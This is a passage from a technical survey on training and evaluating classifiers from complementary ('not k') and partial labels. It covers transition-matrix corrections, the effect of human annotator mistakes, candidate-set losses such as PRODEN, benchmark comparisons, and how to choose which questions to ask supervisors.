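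They then replaced half of these rejections with random draws from all ten answers, without changing the supplied matrix. This made 5% of the rejections mistaken. Choosing the closest column gave 89.0% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for choosing the most probable answer. Letting training adjust the matrix, instead of keeping it fixed, also helped in the noisier tests.

### Rejections selected completely at random

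*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) replaces the matrix with a single rejection rate for each answer. It assumes that every item for which k is wrong receives the label "not k" with the same probability c_k. An item can receive several rejections or none. This might describe a hospital with three cardiologists and one neurologist, where rejections of heart disease are common, rejections of neurological disease are rare, and no specialist chooses which patients to see.

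The items labelled "not k" are then a random sample of all items for which k is wrong. Let π_k be the share of items whose correct answer is k. Subtraction gives the contribution to the risk of the items that do belong to k:

(average of L_k over all items) − (1 − π_k) × (average of L_k over items with k rejected).

Adding these terms over all K answers gives an unbiased estimate of the risk. With zero-one loss, it becomes an accuracy estimate:

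A = 1 − Σ_k (1 − π_k) × (share of the items with k rejected on which the model answers k).

The analyst needs the shares π_k but no correct answer for any individual item. Existing methods can estimate the shares from the rejections under an extra condition, roughly that the items of one class don't look like a mixture that includes the others. Wang, Ishida and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of items with and without each rejection grow, the trained classifier approaches the best available one at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The result still holds when they take the absolute value of terms that could turn negative.

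In one MNIST test, some answers were rejected more often than others. A small network trained by gradient ascent on the uniform estimator reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when rejections were uniform. The new method's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.0%. The experiments supplied the true class shares. Slightly wrong shares did little harm, but badly wrong ones lowered accuracy.

The assumption allows supervisors to reject some answers more often than others, but they must be as likely to say "not 8" when the digit is a 3 as when it is a 1. It therefore fails when supervisors avoid rejecting answers that look plausible, the habit that inflates accuracy estimates most. It also fails when they reject a correct answer by mistake.

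### What human annotators do

For years, researchers tested all these methods on simulated rejections. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected real ones in *CLImage*. Crowdworkers saw an image with four labels drawn at random and had to pick one that was wrong. Three workers judged each image, and the existing answer keys showed how often they rejected the correct label. The share of mistaken rejections was 3.9% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on a version of CIFAR with 20 classes. On two image sets derived from ImageNet, it was 5.2% with ten classes and 3.2% with 20.

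Those rates are for all images, but a worker can only reject the correct label if it is among the four on the screen. With ten classes that happens 40% of the time, so the workers rejected the correct label in about one in ten of the cases where they could. With 20 classes the figure is about one in seven. A worker who clicked at random would have rejected the correct label on 10% of all images with ten classes and 5% with 20. With a 3.9% error rate, the uniform accuracy estimator would give a ten-class model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of about 59%, before any effect of unevenness.

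The workers rejected some labels more often than others. On CIFAR-10 they often rejected "airplane" and "automobile", and on one of the ImageNet sets they rejected "pizza" and "torch" more often than "cardigan" and "alp". Their choices also depended on the image's true class. For pictures of vehicles, they tended to reject animal labels. Classifiers seldom confuse a truck with a cat, so these rejections ruled out mistakes that a model rarely makes.

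Wang, Mai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one rejection per image and compared the results with those from simulated uniform rejections. Training on ordinary labels gave 82.8% accuracy with ten classes and 63.8% with 20. "Measured matrix" means the method received the true transition frequencies, calculated from the answer key.

| Method | Uniform, 10 classes | Human, 10 classes | Uniform, 20 classes | Human, 20 classes |
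|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss, −ln(1 − p̄) | 63.8 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Forward correction, uniform matrix | 64.2 | 34.8 | 21.5 | 8.0 |
| Forward correction, measured matrix | 61.3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent, uniform matrix | 50.2 | 34.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |

In 2026, Mai and colleagues found a similar gap using a larger network and a matrix estimated from five correct answers per class. Forward correction reached 39.3% on CIFAR-10 with human rejections and 65.0% with uniform ones. It reached 56.6% with rejections from a vision-language model, an AI system that reads images and text.

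To find the cause, Wang, Mai and colleagues removed the faults one at a time. Gradually deleting the mistaken rejections raised accuracy towards the uniform result. Adding the same level of mistakes to uniform rejections lowered accuracy by almost exactly as much as the human data did. They conclude that the mistakes cause most of the loss in accuracy and the unevenness causes very little.

Errors in 4% of the data can do so much damage because a clean rejection carries little information, and nearly all of it comes from the certainty that one answer is impossible. With ten equally common classes and rejections spread evenly over the wrong answers, a clean rejection conveys 0.152 bits about the correct answer. At an error rate of 3.9%, it conveys 0.038 bits, a quarter as much. The 50,000 rejections for CIFAR-10 then carry at most as much information as about 560 ordinary labels, down from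 2,300.

The finding about unevenness comes from workers who were shown four random labels. This limited how uneven their rejections could be, because even a favourite label appeared on only 40% of screens. Methods that assumed uniformity failed badly on Lin and Lin's strongly uneven rejections, and supervisors with a free choice might come closer to that level of unevenness. The finding is also about training, and an accuracy estimate can still be badly wrong if supervisors avoid rejecting the wrong answers the model typically gives.

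In one comparison on ten-class human data, forward correction with the measured matrix peaked at 38.9% accuracy but fell to 28.9% by the end of training, when the uniform matrix gave 34.1%. Stopping at the peak required ordinary labels. A blend of the two matrices gave better final results than the measured matrix alone, which suggests that the uniform matrix reduces overfitting. Choosing the learning rate with held-back human rejections instead of ordinary labels lowered accuracy by up to about 5 points.

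Accuracy rose with more rejections per image. With all three workers' labels, forward correction with the measured matrix peaked at 49.8% on ten classes and 24.2% on 20. Wang, Ishida and colleagues report 42.0% and 20.1% for their class-rate method on the same data with a ResNet, the best in their comparison. Their comparison did not include forward correction, and the training conditions differed, so it is unclear which method suits human rejections better.

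### Losses that tolerate mistakes

Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama proposed a different remedy in 2022. According to *CLImage*, they gave conditions under which a loss is robust to errors in the transition matrix, proposed five losses based on those conditions, and extended the results to mistaken rejections. One of the five is the *mean absolute error*, which for a classifier is proportional to one minus the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

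A short calculation shows why such a loss can help. The K possible values of 1 − p_j always add up to the same constant, C. If a share e of otherwise uniform rejections are mistaken, the corrected loss for an item with correct answer y averages

eC + (1 − Ke) × L_y.

This is the ordinary loss, rescaled and shifted. When e is below 1/K, the same classifier minimizes both, so training doesn't require knowing e. This doesn't hold for log loss, because its K values don't add up to a constant.

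The guarantee did not carry over to human data. On uniform rejections with simulated mistakes, training with the mean absolute error loss reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for forward correction. On the human rejections, its accuracy was 23 points lower, and accuracy with the other four robust losses fell by 12 to 22 points. Wang, Mai and colleagues infer that human mistakes differ in some basic way from simulated ones, but they do not explain the difference. The calculation above assumes that the remaining rejections are uniform, which the workers' rejections were not.

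### Finding the mistaken rejections

Another approach is to try to remove the mistaken rejections rather than tolerate them. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) uses a small set of images with known correct answers, 2,000 in most of its experiments. It matches each training image to that set by visual features to find the class the image most resembles. If the supervisor rejected that class, the method flags the rejection as mistaken.

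An existing tool for finding bad training data goes wrong on rejections. It compares the images that carry a label with known examples of that class and flags labels whose images don't fit. But most images labelled "not cat" aren't cats, and the ones that look most like cats are the mistakes. Mai, Lin and Nguyen prove that the tool's score is uninformative when the error rate is 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and reversed below that. The tool appears to work at error rates around 25%, which simulated tests often use. But human error rates are below 1/K, where it can rank mistaken rejections as the most trustworthy data.

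They also give a formula for the share of flagged rejections that are truly mistaken. If the matching step misclassifies a share b of images, that share is

e(1 − b) / [e(1 − b) + (1 − e) × b/(K − 1)].

With ten classes, e = 0.039 and b = 0.1, about 77% of the flags are right. The method catches 90% of the mistakes and leaves an error rate near 0.4%. If b rises to 0.3, fewer than half of the flags are right.

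When a rejection is mistaken, the rejected answer is the correct one, so a rejection flagged as mistaken can return to the training set as an ordinary label. This only helps when the flags are accurate, because every false flag adds a wrong label. On human and simulated data, a mistaken rejection scored as more suspect than a valid one over 95% of the time, and cleaning the data improved results with every training loss that Mai, Lin and Nguyen tried.

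They note that an ordinary classifier fitted to the known answers detects mistakes equally well, so it is unclear what the rejections still add. By the count above, which ignores anything that known unevenness contributes, 2,000 correct answers hold more information than 50,000 human rejections of CIFAR-10 images, so it is probably worth training on them too. For questions that supervisors can't answer, the known answers would have to come from easier questions, and b would be highest on the hard ones. The formula also assumes that the matching errors are independent of the supervisors' mistakes. If the supervisor and the method both confuse a ship in fog with an aeroplane, the supervisor may reject "ship" and the method won't detect the mistake.

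### When rejection chances vary from item to item

A transition matrix has one column for each correct answer, so it can't represent differences in how supervisors reject wrong answers among cases that share a correct answer. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, A to D, and every patient has a digestive disease (B). Half are typical cases, and the other half have chest pain that suggests a heart problem (A). For the typical patients, doctors may reject A two thirds of the time and C and D one sixth of the time each. For the patients with chest pain, they may never reject A and reject C and D equally often. Over all patients, each wrong answer then receives a third of the rejections, so the matrix looks uniform.

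A model that diagnoses the typical cases correctly and answers A for everyone with chest pain is 50% accurate. Doctors never reject its answers, so its estimated accuracy is 100%. Checking the matrix against known answers would not reveal this error, however many known answers the analyst had.

Most of the guarantees in this section fail in such a case. The general unbiased estimator and the theorem of Yu and colleagues both require that rejections depend only on the correct answer. The class-rate method requires that "not A" be equally likely for every patient who doesn't have A. Using anchor points makes the problem worse, because they come from typical cases, on which doctors reject A most often. Lin and Lin's argument still holds, with a weaker bound, if ε is at least as large as the biggest gap between the assumed column and the true rejection chances on any item. In the example, this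 adds 200 percentage points to the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing.

On real images the problem looks milder. Wang, Mai and colleagues replaced each human rejection with a random one drawn from the measured matrix, which removes any dependence on the individual image. Across nine training methods, accuracy changed by less than 4 points and usually fell slightly, so any such dependence in the human rejections was not harming accuracy. Mai and colleagues hypothesize that most rejections follow a common matrix and a minority depend on the item. But the random choice of four labels limits how much workers can respond to an individual image. The test also measured training accuracy, not the error of an accuracy estimate, which is the problem in the chest-pain example.

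Choosing at random which answer to ask about also removes this dependence. It can't stop supervisors from making more mistakes on some items than on others, or from changing what they catch as a model learns from them, a problem discussed in a later section.

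## When several answers are ruled out at once

If supervisors reject m of the K possible answers to one item, K − m answers remain in its candidate set. With ten answers, "not 2, not 5 and not 9" gives the same information as "one of the other seven". Research on complementary labels differs from research on partial labels mainly in its assumptions about how candidate sets arise.

*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko et al., 2020) extends the uniform assumption to several rejections. The number of rejected answers, m, may vary from item to item, but for any given m, every set of m wrong answers is equally likely. A computer can enforce this by drawing m answers at random and asking whether the correct one is among them. If it is not, all m are rejected.

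*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2020) starts from the candidate set instead. It assumes that every set containing the correct answer, except the full list, is equally likely. This is the same model with a particular distribution of m, which averages 4.5 rejections per item when there are ten answers. To collect such data, a computer draws a set at random and an annotator says whether it contains the correct answer, which it does exactly half the time. Feng, Lv and colleagues keep only the sets that get a "yes", but those that get a "no" would be just as useful, because the answers outside a rejected set form a candidate set with the same distribution.

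### One loss for the whole set

Under the uniform model, Feng, Kaneko and colleagues give an unbiased loss for an item with m rejections:

(sum of L_j over the remaining answers) − ((K − 1 − m)/m) × (sum of L_k over the rejected answers).

The estimator is unbiased because the losses of wrong answers cancel in expectation. Supervisors reject any given wrong answer with probability m/(K − 1), and its loss then has weight −(K − 1 − m)/m. With probability (K − 1 − m)/(K − 1) they don't reject it, and its loss has weight 1. These two contributions sum to zero, leaving only the correct answer's loss.

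With one rejection, this formula is the same as the one in the section on unbiased training, and with K − 1 rejections it is the ordinary loss. The negative weights that cause overfitting shrink quickly toward zero as more answers are rejected. With ten possible answers, the weight on each rejected answer is −8 for one rejection, −2 for three and −0.8 for five.

With zero-one loss, the formula again gives an accuracy estimate, in which each exposed error counts as (K − 1)/m errors. If a model is 80% accurate on ten-option questions, an item with three rejected answers provides as much information about its accuracy as about 0.29 ordinary labels, while three items with one rejected answer each together provide as much as 0.27.

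A program could also split the set into single rejections and train on each one separately. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues argue that this dilutes the information. If supervisors reject three of ten answers, the correct answer is one of seven candidates, but in each of the separate records it is one of nine. For the unbiased loss, however, a short calculation shows that nothing is lost. The average of the three single-rejection losses is

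(sum of all ten losses) − 3 × (sum of the three rejected losses),

and the whole-set formula gives exactly the same value.

Splitting an item's rejections into separate records that each count once gives an item with six rejections six times the weight of an item with one. Supervisors probably rule out more answers on easy items, so the training objective would favour easy items.

Splitting also changes any loss that isn't a weighted sum of the L_j, such as the logarithmic surrogate −ln(1 − p̄). Suppose a model with four options puts a probability of 0.45 on each of two rejected answers and 0.05 on each of the others. If the loss is applied to one rejection at a time, each step lowers the score of that rejected answer but raises the score of the other, so the steps nearly cancel and each score falls by only 0.08. If p̄ is instead the total probability on both rejected answers, each score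 falls by 0.45. In the experiments of Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, splitting worked well, but methods that used the whole set did better.

### Ambiguity degree and what fitting the sets can achieve

Without the uniform model, we need another guarantee that a wrong answer will eventually be rejected. Cour and colleagues measure this with the ambiguity degree from the first section, γ, which is the highest probability, across all items and wrong answers, that a wrong answer is not rejected. γ is 0 when every item has an ordinary label, and 1 when some wrong answer is never rejected on some item. With m uniform rejections, γ is 1 − m/(K − 1), the lowest value possible for sets of that size. With ten answers, that is 0.89 for one rejection and 0.67 for three.

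Call the share of items on which a model gives a rejected answer its *set error*. Every mistake has at least a 1 − γ chance of exposure, so

set error ≤ true error rate ≤ set error/(1 − γ).

Suppose every wrong answer to every item has at least a 10% chance of rejection, so that γ is at most 0.9. If supervisors reject 2% of a model's answers, its error rate is between 2% and 20%, apart from sampling error. This range is wide, but it holds even when rejections aren't uniform, as long as they are truthful and the 10% minimum holds on every item. In the chest-pain example from the previous section, where doctors never reject a heart problem, γ is 1 and the upper limit disappears.

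Liu and Dietterich proved that learning succeeds whenever γ is below 1, provided that the family of classifiers has limited flexibility and includes one that is always right. With enough data (the next section gives the numbers), any classifier in the family that fits every candidate set is then close to correct.

When γ is 1, a classifier can fit every set and always be wrong. In the three-answer example from the first section, the supervisor never rejects 1, so a classifier that always predicts 1 fits every set. If the correct answer is always 2 or 3, that classifier is always wrong.

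| Correct answer | Rejected | Candidate set | Does "1" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | {1, 2} | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | {1, 3} | Yes |

A classifier that always answers 1 has a set error of zero and a true error rate of 100%. The correct classifier also has a set error of zero, so minimizing set error alone does not favor it over the first.

The condition γ < 1 is stricter than necessary. Liu and Dietterich describe a case in which answer 2 always remains in the candidate set with answer 1, but no classifier in the family confuses the two, so learning by fitting the candidate sets still works. This method cannot work if some classifier in the family makes mistakes but always gives an answer in the candidate set.

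The same problem occurs when a weak label describes several items together. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) study learners that are given, for example, two handwritten digits and only their sum. They prove that the sum is enough to learn to read single digits. But if each item is a 0 or a 1 and the label shows only whether the two differ, a classifier that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere fits all the data and gets every item wrong.

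### What known rejection rates can add

Fitting the candidate sets uses only the fact that a rejected answer is wrong. An analyst who also knows how often supervisors reject each answer can learn from the answers they did not reject. Yoshida and colleagues show this with *positive-unlabeled* data, in which some members of one class have a confirmed label and all other examples are unlabeled.

Suppose a registry confirms a disease in 40% of the people who have it and never records that anyone is healthy. A confirmed patient has the candidate set {ill}, and everyone else has {ill, healthy}. "Ill" is in every set, so γ is 1, and a classifier that calls everyone ill fits perfectly. But the transition matrix is

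| | Person is ill | Person is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| {ill} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {ill, healthy} | 0.6 | 1 |

and it has an inverse. If the registry has confirmed 10% of a group of similar people, then 25% of the group are ill, and the best single answer for the group is "healthy". The corrected loss is 2.5 L_ill − 1.5 L_healthy for a confirmed patient and L_healthy for everyone else. For a person who is ill, it averages 0.4 × (2.5 L_ill − 1.5 L_healthy) + 0.6 L_healthy, which is L_ill.

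All of this assumes that the registry confirms 40% of cases. If it confirms only 10%, the same records mean that everyone in the group is ill. The records alone don't show which rate is right, and overseers who share a blind spot may have no way to find out, as a later section discusses.

Conversely, γ can be well below 1 when there is no inverse. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, the candidate sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and each correct answer produces the two sets that contain it equally often. No wrong answer survives more than half the time. But a group split evenly between answers 1 and 2 produces all four sets equally often, as does a group split evenly between 3 and 4, so inverting the rates can't tell these groups apart. Fitting the sets still works if similar items share one definite answer, since a group that draws only {1, 3} and {1, 4} must have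 1 as its answer. With two or three possible answers, γ < 1 guarantees an inverse.

| Situation | γ | Fitting the sets | Inverting known rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, one uniform rejection | 0.67 | Works | Works |
| Three answers, answer 1 never rejected | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Disease registry | 1 | Fails | Works |
| Four answers, four possible pairs | 0.5 | Works | Fails |

The entries for fitting assume that each item has one definite answer that a classifier could find.

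### Choosing among the remaining candidates

Training on a candidate set requires a rule for dividing credit among its members. The oldest rule averages the loss over all of them. With log loss, this pushes the model towards splitting probability evenly among them, even after it has begun to favour the correct answer.

In *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose counting only the smallest loss in the set, the one for the candidate the model considers most likely. They prove that, with unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the same classifier as training on ordinary labels. The proof requires that γ is below 1, that every item has one definite answer, and that the underlying loss is log loss or squared error. In practice the rule is fragile, because a model that starts by favouring the wrong candidate will keep reinforcing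 that choice.

Their practical method, PRODEN, is a compromise between the two:

1. Give every candidate for an item equal weight.
2. Take a training step on the weighted average of the candidates' losses.
3. Reset the weights to the model's current probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 over the set.
4. Use the new weights when the item next comes up.

The table compares the rules for an item whose correct answer is 1 and whose candidate set is {1, 2}. Each entry is the change in an answer's score from one training step with log loss. In one case the model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and in the other 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

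| Rule | Favours 1: change in 1 | Favours 1: change in 2 | Favours 2: change in 1 | Favours 2: change in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Smallest loss | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| PRODEN, current weights | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |

With a single rejection and current weights, PRODEN takes the same step as the logarithmic surrogate loss, so it also needs similar items with different candidate sets to correct an early mistake. Lv and colleagues expect this correction because neural networks tend to learn frequent patterns before they memorise individual labels. If γ is below 1, the correct answer appears more consistently than any other in the candidate sets of similar items.

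### Consistent methods

Feng, Lv and colleagues reached the same algorithm from the theory. Let η_i be the probability that answer i is correct for an item, before anyone sees its candidate set S. Under their uniform model, the ordinary risk is

R(f) = ½ × E[Σ_i (η_i / Σ_{j in S} η_j) L_i],

where i runs over all K answers, including the rejected ones. Their algorithm drops the rejected answers. Chiang and Sugiyama set this formula beside a later one from *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (2021), which sums over the candidates only and needs no factor of ½. In that version, the fraction is simply the probability that i is correct given the set.

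The later formula holds whenever the chance of seeing a particular set is the same whichever of its possible correct answers is the true one. That chance may differ between sets and between items, and nobody has to know it. The disease registry breaks this condition, because {ill, healthy} appears for 60% of ill people and 100% of healthy ones. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that learning is possible, since supervisors who never reject anything also meet it.

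Feng, Lv and colleagues call a method *risk-consistent* if it estimates the risk of any given classifier without bias. Their formula does this if the probabilities η_i are known, but training is supposed to find those probabilities. The algorithm substitutes the model's own predictions, which makes it identical to PRODEN. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

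A *classifier-consistent* method finds the right classifier with unlimited data but need not estimate its risk. Feng, Lv and colleagues obtain one by applying forward correction to whole sets. With ten answers there are 1,022 possible sets, but the program doesn't have to store a matrix for them. Up to a constant, the loss is

−ln(total probability on the candidates).

In the experiments, each image had a uniformly drawn candidate set. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the risk-consistent method reached 77.9% accuracy and the classifier-consistent one 75.8%. Gradient ascent on the unbiased loss reached 72.2%. The uncorrected unbiased loss reached only 17.7%, so it still overfits with several rejections per image. On simpler images, using candidate sets reduced accuracy very little. A small convolutional network reached 94.0% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, against 95.3% with ordinary labels.

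They attribute the risk-consistent method's lead to a tighter error bound and to deep networks' ability to estimate the weights well. The gradients suggest a simpler reason. With log loss and up-to-date weights, the two methods take exactly the same training step. The methods differ because the published algorithm starts with equal weights and then uses those stored on the previous pass through the data. This delay may keep the network from settling on an answer too early, but the experiment didn't vary it.

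The ranking also depends on how the sets are generated. Feng, Lv and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a DenseNet, using sets that fit their uniform model poorly.

| Method | Uniform sets | Poorly matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-consistent | 78.5 | 68.2 |
| Classifier-consistent | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.9 | 41.6 |
| Pairwise loss from 2017 | 54.2 | 66.0 |

The pairwise loss improved by 12 points and nearly matched the best method, while the others dropped by 10 to 30 points. Someone who compared the methods only on uniform sets would have dismissed the pairwise loss.

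Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, tested the total-probability loss on four real datasets, including the faces from *Lost*. The loss had the best average rank of twelve methods and beat PRODEN on three of the four datasets. They present it as the old averaging rule in a deep network, and conclude that methods needn't work out which candidate is right. But their loss takes the logarithm of a sum, while the old rule averages logarithms. The total-probability loss depends only on the candidates' combined probability, so the network can concentrate that probability on one of them. Their result therefore supports using a simple loss, but not the averaging rule.

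They also point out that the available theory doesn't explain this success. Their networks had about 100,000 parameters and roughly 10,000 training items, and the error bounds for models that flexible are too loose to be informative.

### Comparisons on human candidate sets

By 2025 there were dozens of methods, and their published results were often inconsistent. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found two papers that ranked the same algorithms differently on the same data with the same network. They also found that most papers used ordinary labels to choose training settings, even though such labels are supposed to be unavailable in partial-label learning. For many methods, adding those labels to the training data would have helped more than using them to choose settings. Their benchmark, PLENCH, tests 27 algorithms under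 common conditions on eleven real datasets.

Two of the datasets are new and use CIFAR-10 images. For each image, ten crowdworkers selected every label they thought might be correct. *Aggregate* combines all ten workers' selections, and *Vaguest* keeps only the largest selection made by one worker. Vaguest often omits the correct label, which amounts to wrongly rejecting it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the methods, with settings chosen without ordinary labels.

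| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0 | 75.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| Classifier-consistent | 80.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 | 68.8 |
| Forward correction | 81.2 | 70.0 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 35.6 |
| ABS-GCE (averages a bounded loss) | 74.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| DIRK (adds representation learning) | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
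| PiCO+ (built for missing correct labels) | 60.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 |

No method performs best in every setting. On Vaguest, DIRK scores 5 points higher than PRODEN with a ResNet but 2 points lower with a DenseNet. The averaging method is far behind the best methods on Aggregate but is the best on Vaguest with a DenseNet, probably because its bounded loss limits the damage when a candidate set omits the correct label. PiCO+ was designed for such sets but does much worse than PRODEN on them. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that many simple methods match or beat complicated ones, and Wang and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their 2026 survey.

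These accuracies are weak evidence about supervisors who can only reject answers, because most of the workers could probably have named the right one. They named 1.4 labels per selection on average, which effectively ruled out more than eight of the ten answers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues chose settings without ordinary labels by using the *covering rate*, the share of held-out items for which the model's answer is in the candidate set (one minus the set error). They prove that it ranks classifiers correctly, on average, if the sets are uniform or if each wrong answer stays in the set independently with the same probability. The workers' selections met neither condition, but the covering rate still did well. On Vaguest with a ResNet, 23 of 26 methods came within 3 points of the accuracy they reached when ordinary labels were used to choose both the settings and the stopping point.

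They also tried a score that estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities for the candidates, but it was much less reliable. Forward correction fell from 70% to 43% on the same data when they used this score to choose its settings. This isn't surprising, because an overconfident model gets a high score.

Fuchs and Klein (2025), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning*, model how each answer produces an item's features. Part of their model can learn from the images before it uses any labels, for example by finding features that correspond to wings. Wings in a picture then count in favour of "bird" over the other candidates. Fuchs and Klein report higher accuracy than nine earlier methods in most of their tests.

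### Candidate sets that depend on the item

An annotator is more likely to leave "fox" in the candidate set for a Spitz, a dog that looks like a fox, than for a Corgi. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, study the confusion this causes. They call two items *entangled* if they look alike, have different correct answers, and each have both answers in their candidate sets. For example, a picture of a Spitz and one of an Arctic fox may both have the set {dog, fox}.

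Many recent methods pull the internal representations of similar items together because they assume that similar items share an answer. When two items are entangled, this merges their classes. In a standard test version of CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that 22,455 images, nearly half of the training set, belonged to at least one entangled pair with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Existing methods became much less accurate as the similarity rose.

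Zhao and colleagues' method makes a separate version of each image for every candidate answer. For the Spitz, it makes one version that looks more like a dog and another that looks more like a fox. Training then pulls the dog versions of different images together, and does the same for the fox versions. It also penalizes the model for giving a high probability to a rejected answer, with the largest penalty for the most plausible ones. A Corgi whose set excludes "fox" therefore helps the model separate dogs from foxes. They report that the method reduces the confusion and improves accuracy.

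One version of the method creates the pictures by highlighting the parts of the image that the classifier associates with each candidate. The other uses InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. That model can already depict dogs and foxes, so the classifier gets information that didn't come from the candidate sets. This is a sensible way to separate familiar animals, but there may be no such model for a question that nobody can answer yet.

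## Choosing what to ask and how many answers to collect

The number of replies an analyst needs depends on how much information each one gives, which depends on the question. The table shows the average information, in bits, from four kinds of reply when all K answers to an item are equally likely before the reply.

| Possible answers | Ordinary label | One rejection | Yes or no about one random answer | Yes or no about half the answers |
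|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 | 1 |

Asking whether one randomly chosen answer is correct gives more information on average than a rejection, because the reply is sometimes yes. With 100 possible answers, only one reply in a hundred is yes, but those replies supply about four fifths of the information.

Each new rejection of an answer to the same item gives more information than the one before. Ruling out one of 100 answers gives 0.0145 bits, while ruling out one of the last two gives one bit. Suppose a model has narrowed a patient's illness to two equally likely conditions out of 100. A question about either of them gives one bit. A question about a randomly chosen condition has only a 2% chance of being about one of those two, so it gives 0.02 bits on average. An analyst can get more from each reply by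 asking about several answers at once or about answers that are still plausible.

### Asking about several answers at once

In the method of Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, a computer draws m of the K answers at random, and the supervisor says whether the correct one is among them. They prove that the ordinary risk equals

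R(f) = m × E[average loss over the subset | yes] − (m − 1) × E[average loss over the subset | no].

After a yes, the losses in the subset add up to the correct answer's loss plus the losses of m − 1 random wrong answers. After a no, all m answers in the subset are wrong, so we can use those items to estimate the typical total loss of m − 1 wrong answers. Subtracting that estimate from the total after a yes leaves the correct answer's loss. This works because we draw the subset independently of the item, so the items that get a yes and those that get a no are random samples of the same population.

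With m = 1 the second term disappears, and the formula uses no rejections. The loss for several rejections in the previous section would use them, so this formula is only one of many unbiased ones. The choice among them greatly affects accuracy. With ten answers, "is it one of these seven?" is the same question as "is it one of the other three?" with yes and no swapped, so the two give identical information. On CIFAR-10, however, the uncorrected estimator with a bounded loss reached 65.4% accuracy for subsets of three and 36.9% for subsets of seven. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 85.9% and 40.1%. The weights are 3 and −2 for subsets of three and 7 and −6 for subsets of seven, which makes the second estimate much noisier. An analyst with data on subsets of seven could restate every question in terms of the other three before training. Taking the absolute value of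 negative risk estimates raised the results for subsets of seven to 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on SVHN.

The error bound that Su and colleagues prove has the same weakness. With ten possible answers and a fixed number of questions, the bound is four times as large when each question is about a subset of five answers as when it is about a single answer, even though the questions about subsets give twice as much information. The bound describes their estimator and does not help in choosing which question to ask.

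They drew the subsets and replies from answer keys and did not choose questions adaptively. In 13 of 18 comparisons, their method with a different loss beat all four methods that first convert the replies into candidate sets or rejections. However, it led PRODEN by less than half a point in eight of those 13, and on Fashion-MNIST PRODEN was 3 to 6 points better.

Subset questions also help measure accuracy. The analyst splits the possible answers randomly into halves and checks whether the model's answer and the correct one fall in the same half. They always do when the model is right, and slightly less than half the time when it is wrong. By the earlier variance calculation for single rejections, each such question is worth A/(A + (K − 2)/K) ordinary labels. For a model at 80% accuracy, that is 0.50 labels with ten possible answers and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.18 and 0.018 for a question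 about one random answer.

But someone has to be able to answer the question. A cardiologist can't say whether an illness is one of fifty conditions from every branch of medicine. A panel could, but it might need a specialist for each condition, so getting the extra information could take up to fifty consultations. Subset questions work better when a generalist answers them or when the subset matches someone's expertise, as in "is this an infection?" Subsets matched to expertise are not random, so the formula above doesn't apply, and the analyst would need a transition matrix for the questions actually asked.

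### How many rejections training needs

Ishida and colleagues gave the first error bounds for training on single uniform rejections in 2017. The bounds limit the excess risk, which is the gap between the trained classifier's risk and the lowest risk in its family. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

4K(K − 1)λC + (K − 1)√(8 ln(2/δ)/n)

for the one-versus-all loss, and at most

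8K(K − 1)²λC + (K − 1)²√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

for the pairwise loss. Here n is the number of rejections, λ is the steepest slope of the binary loss, and C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family's scoring functions can match random noise on n items. For linear models C shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the whole bound does too. That is the same rate as with ordinary labels, and no method can improve on it without stronger assumptions.

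The pairwise bound looks far worse because the pairwise loss runs from 0 to K − 1, while the one-versus-all loss runs only from 0 to 2. Relative to those ranges, the second terms are identical and the first terms differ by a factor of four. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which the choice between the two losses made no significant difference.

The one-versus-all bound has a factor of K because there are K scoring functions, and a factor of K − 1 from the multiplier that corrects for learning from rejections. Offsetting that multiplier takes (K − 1)² times as many rejections, as it did for accuracy estimates.

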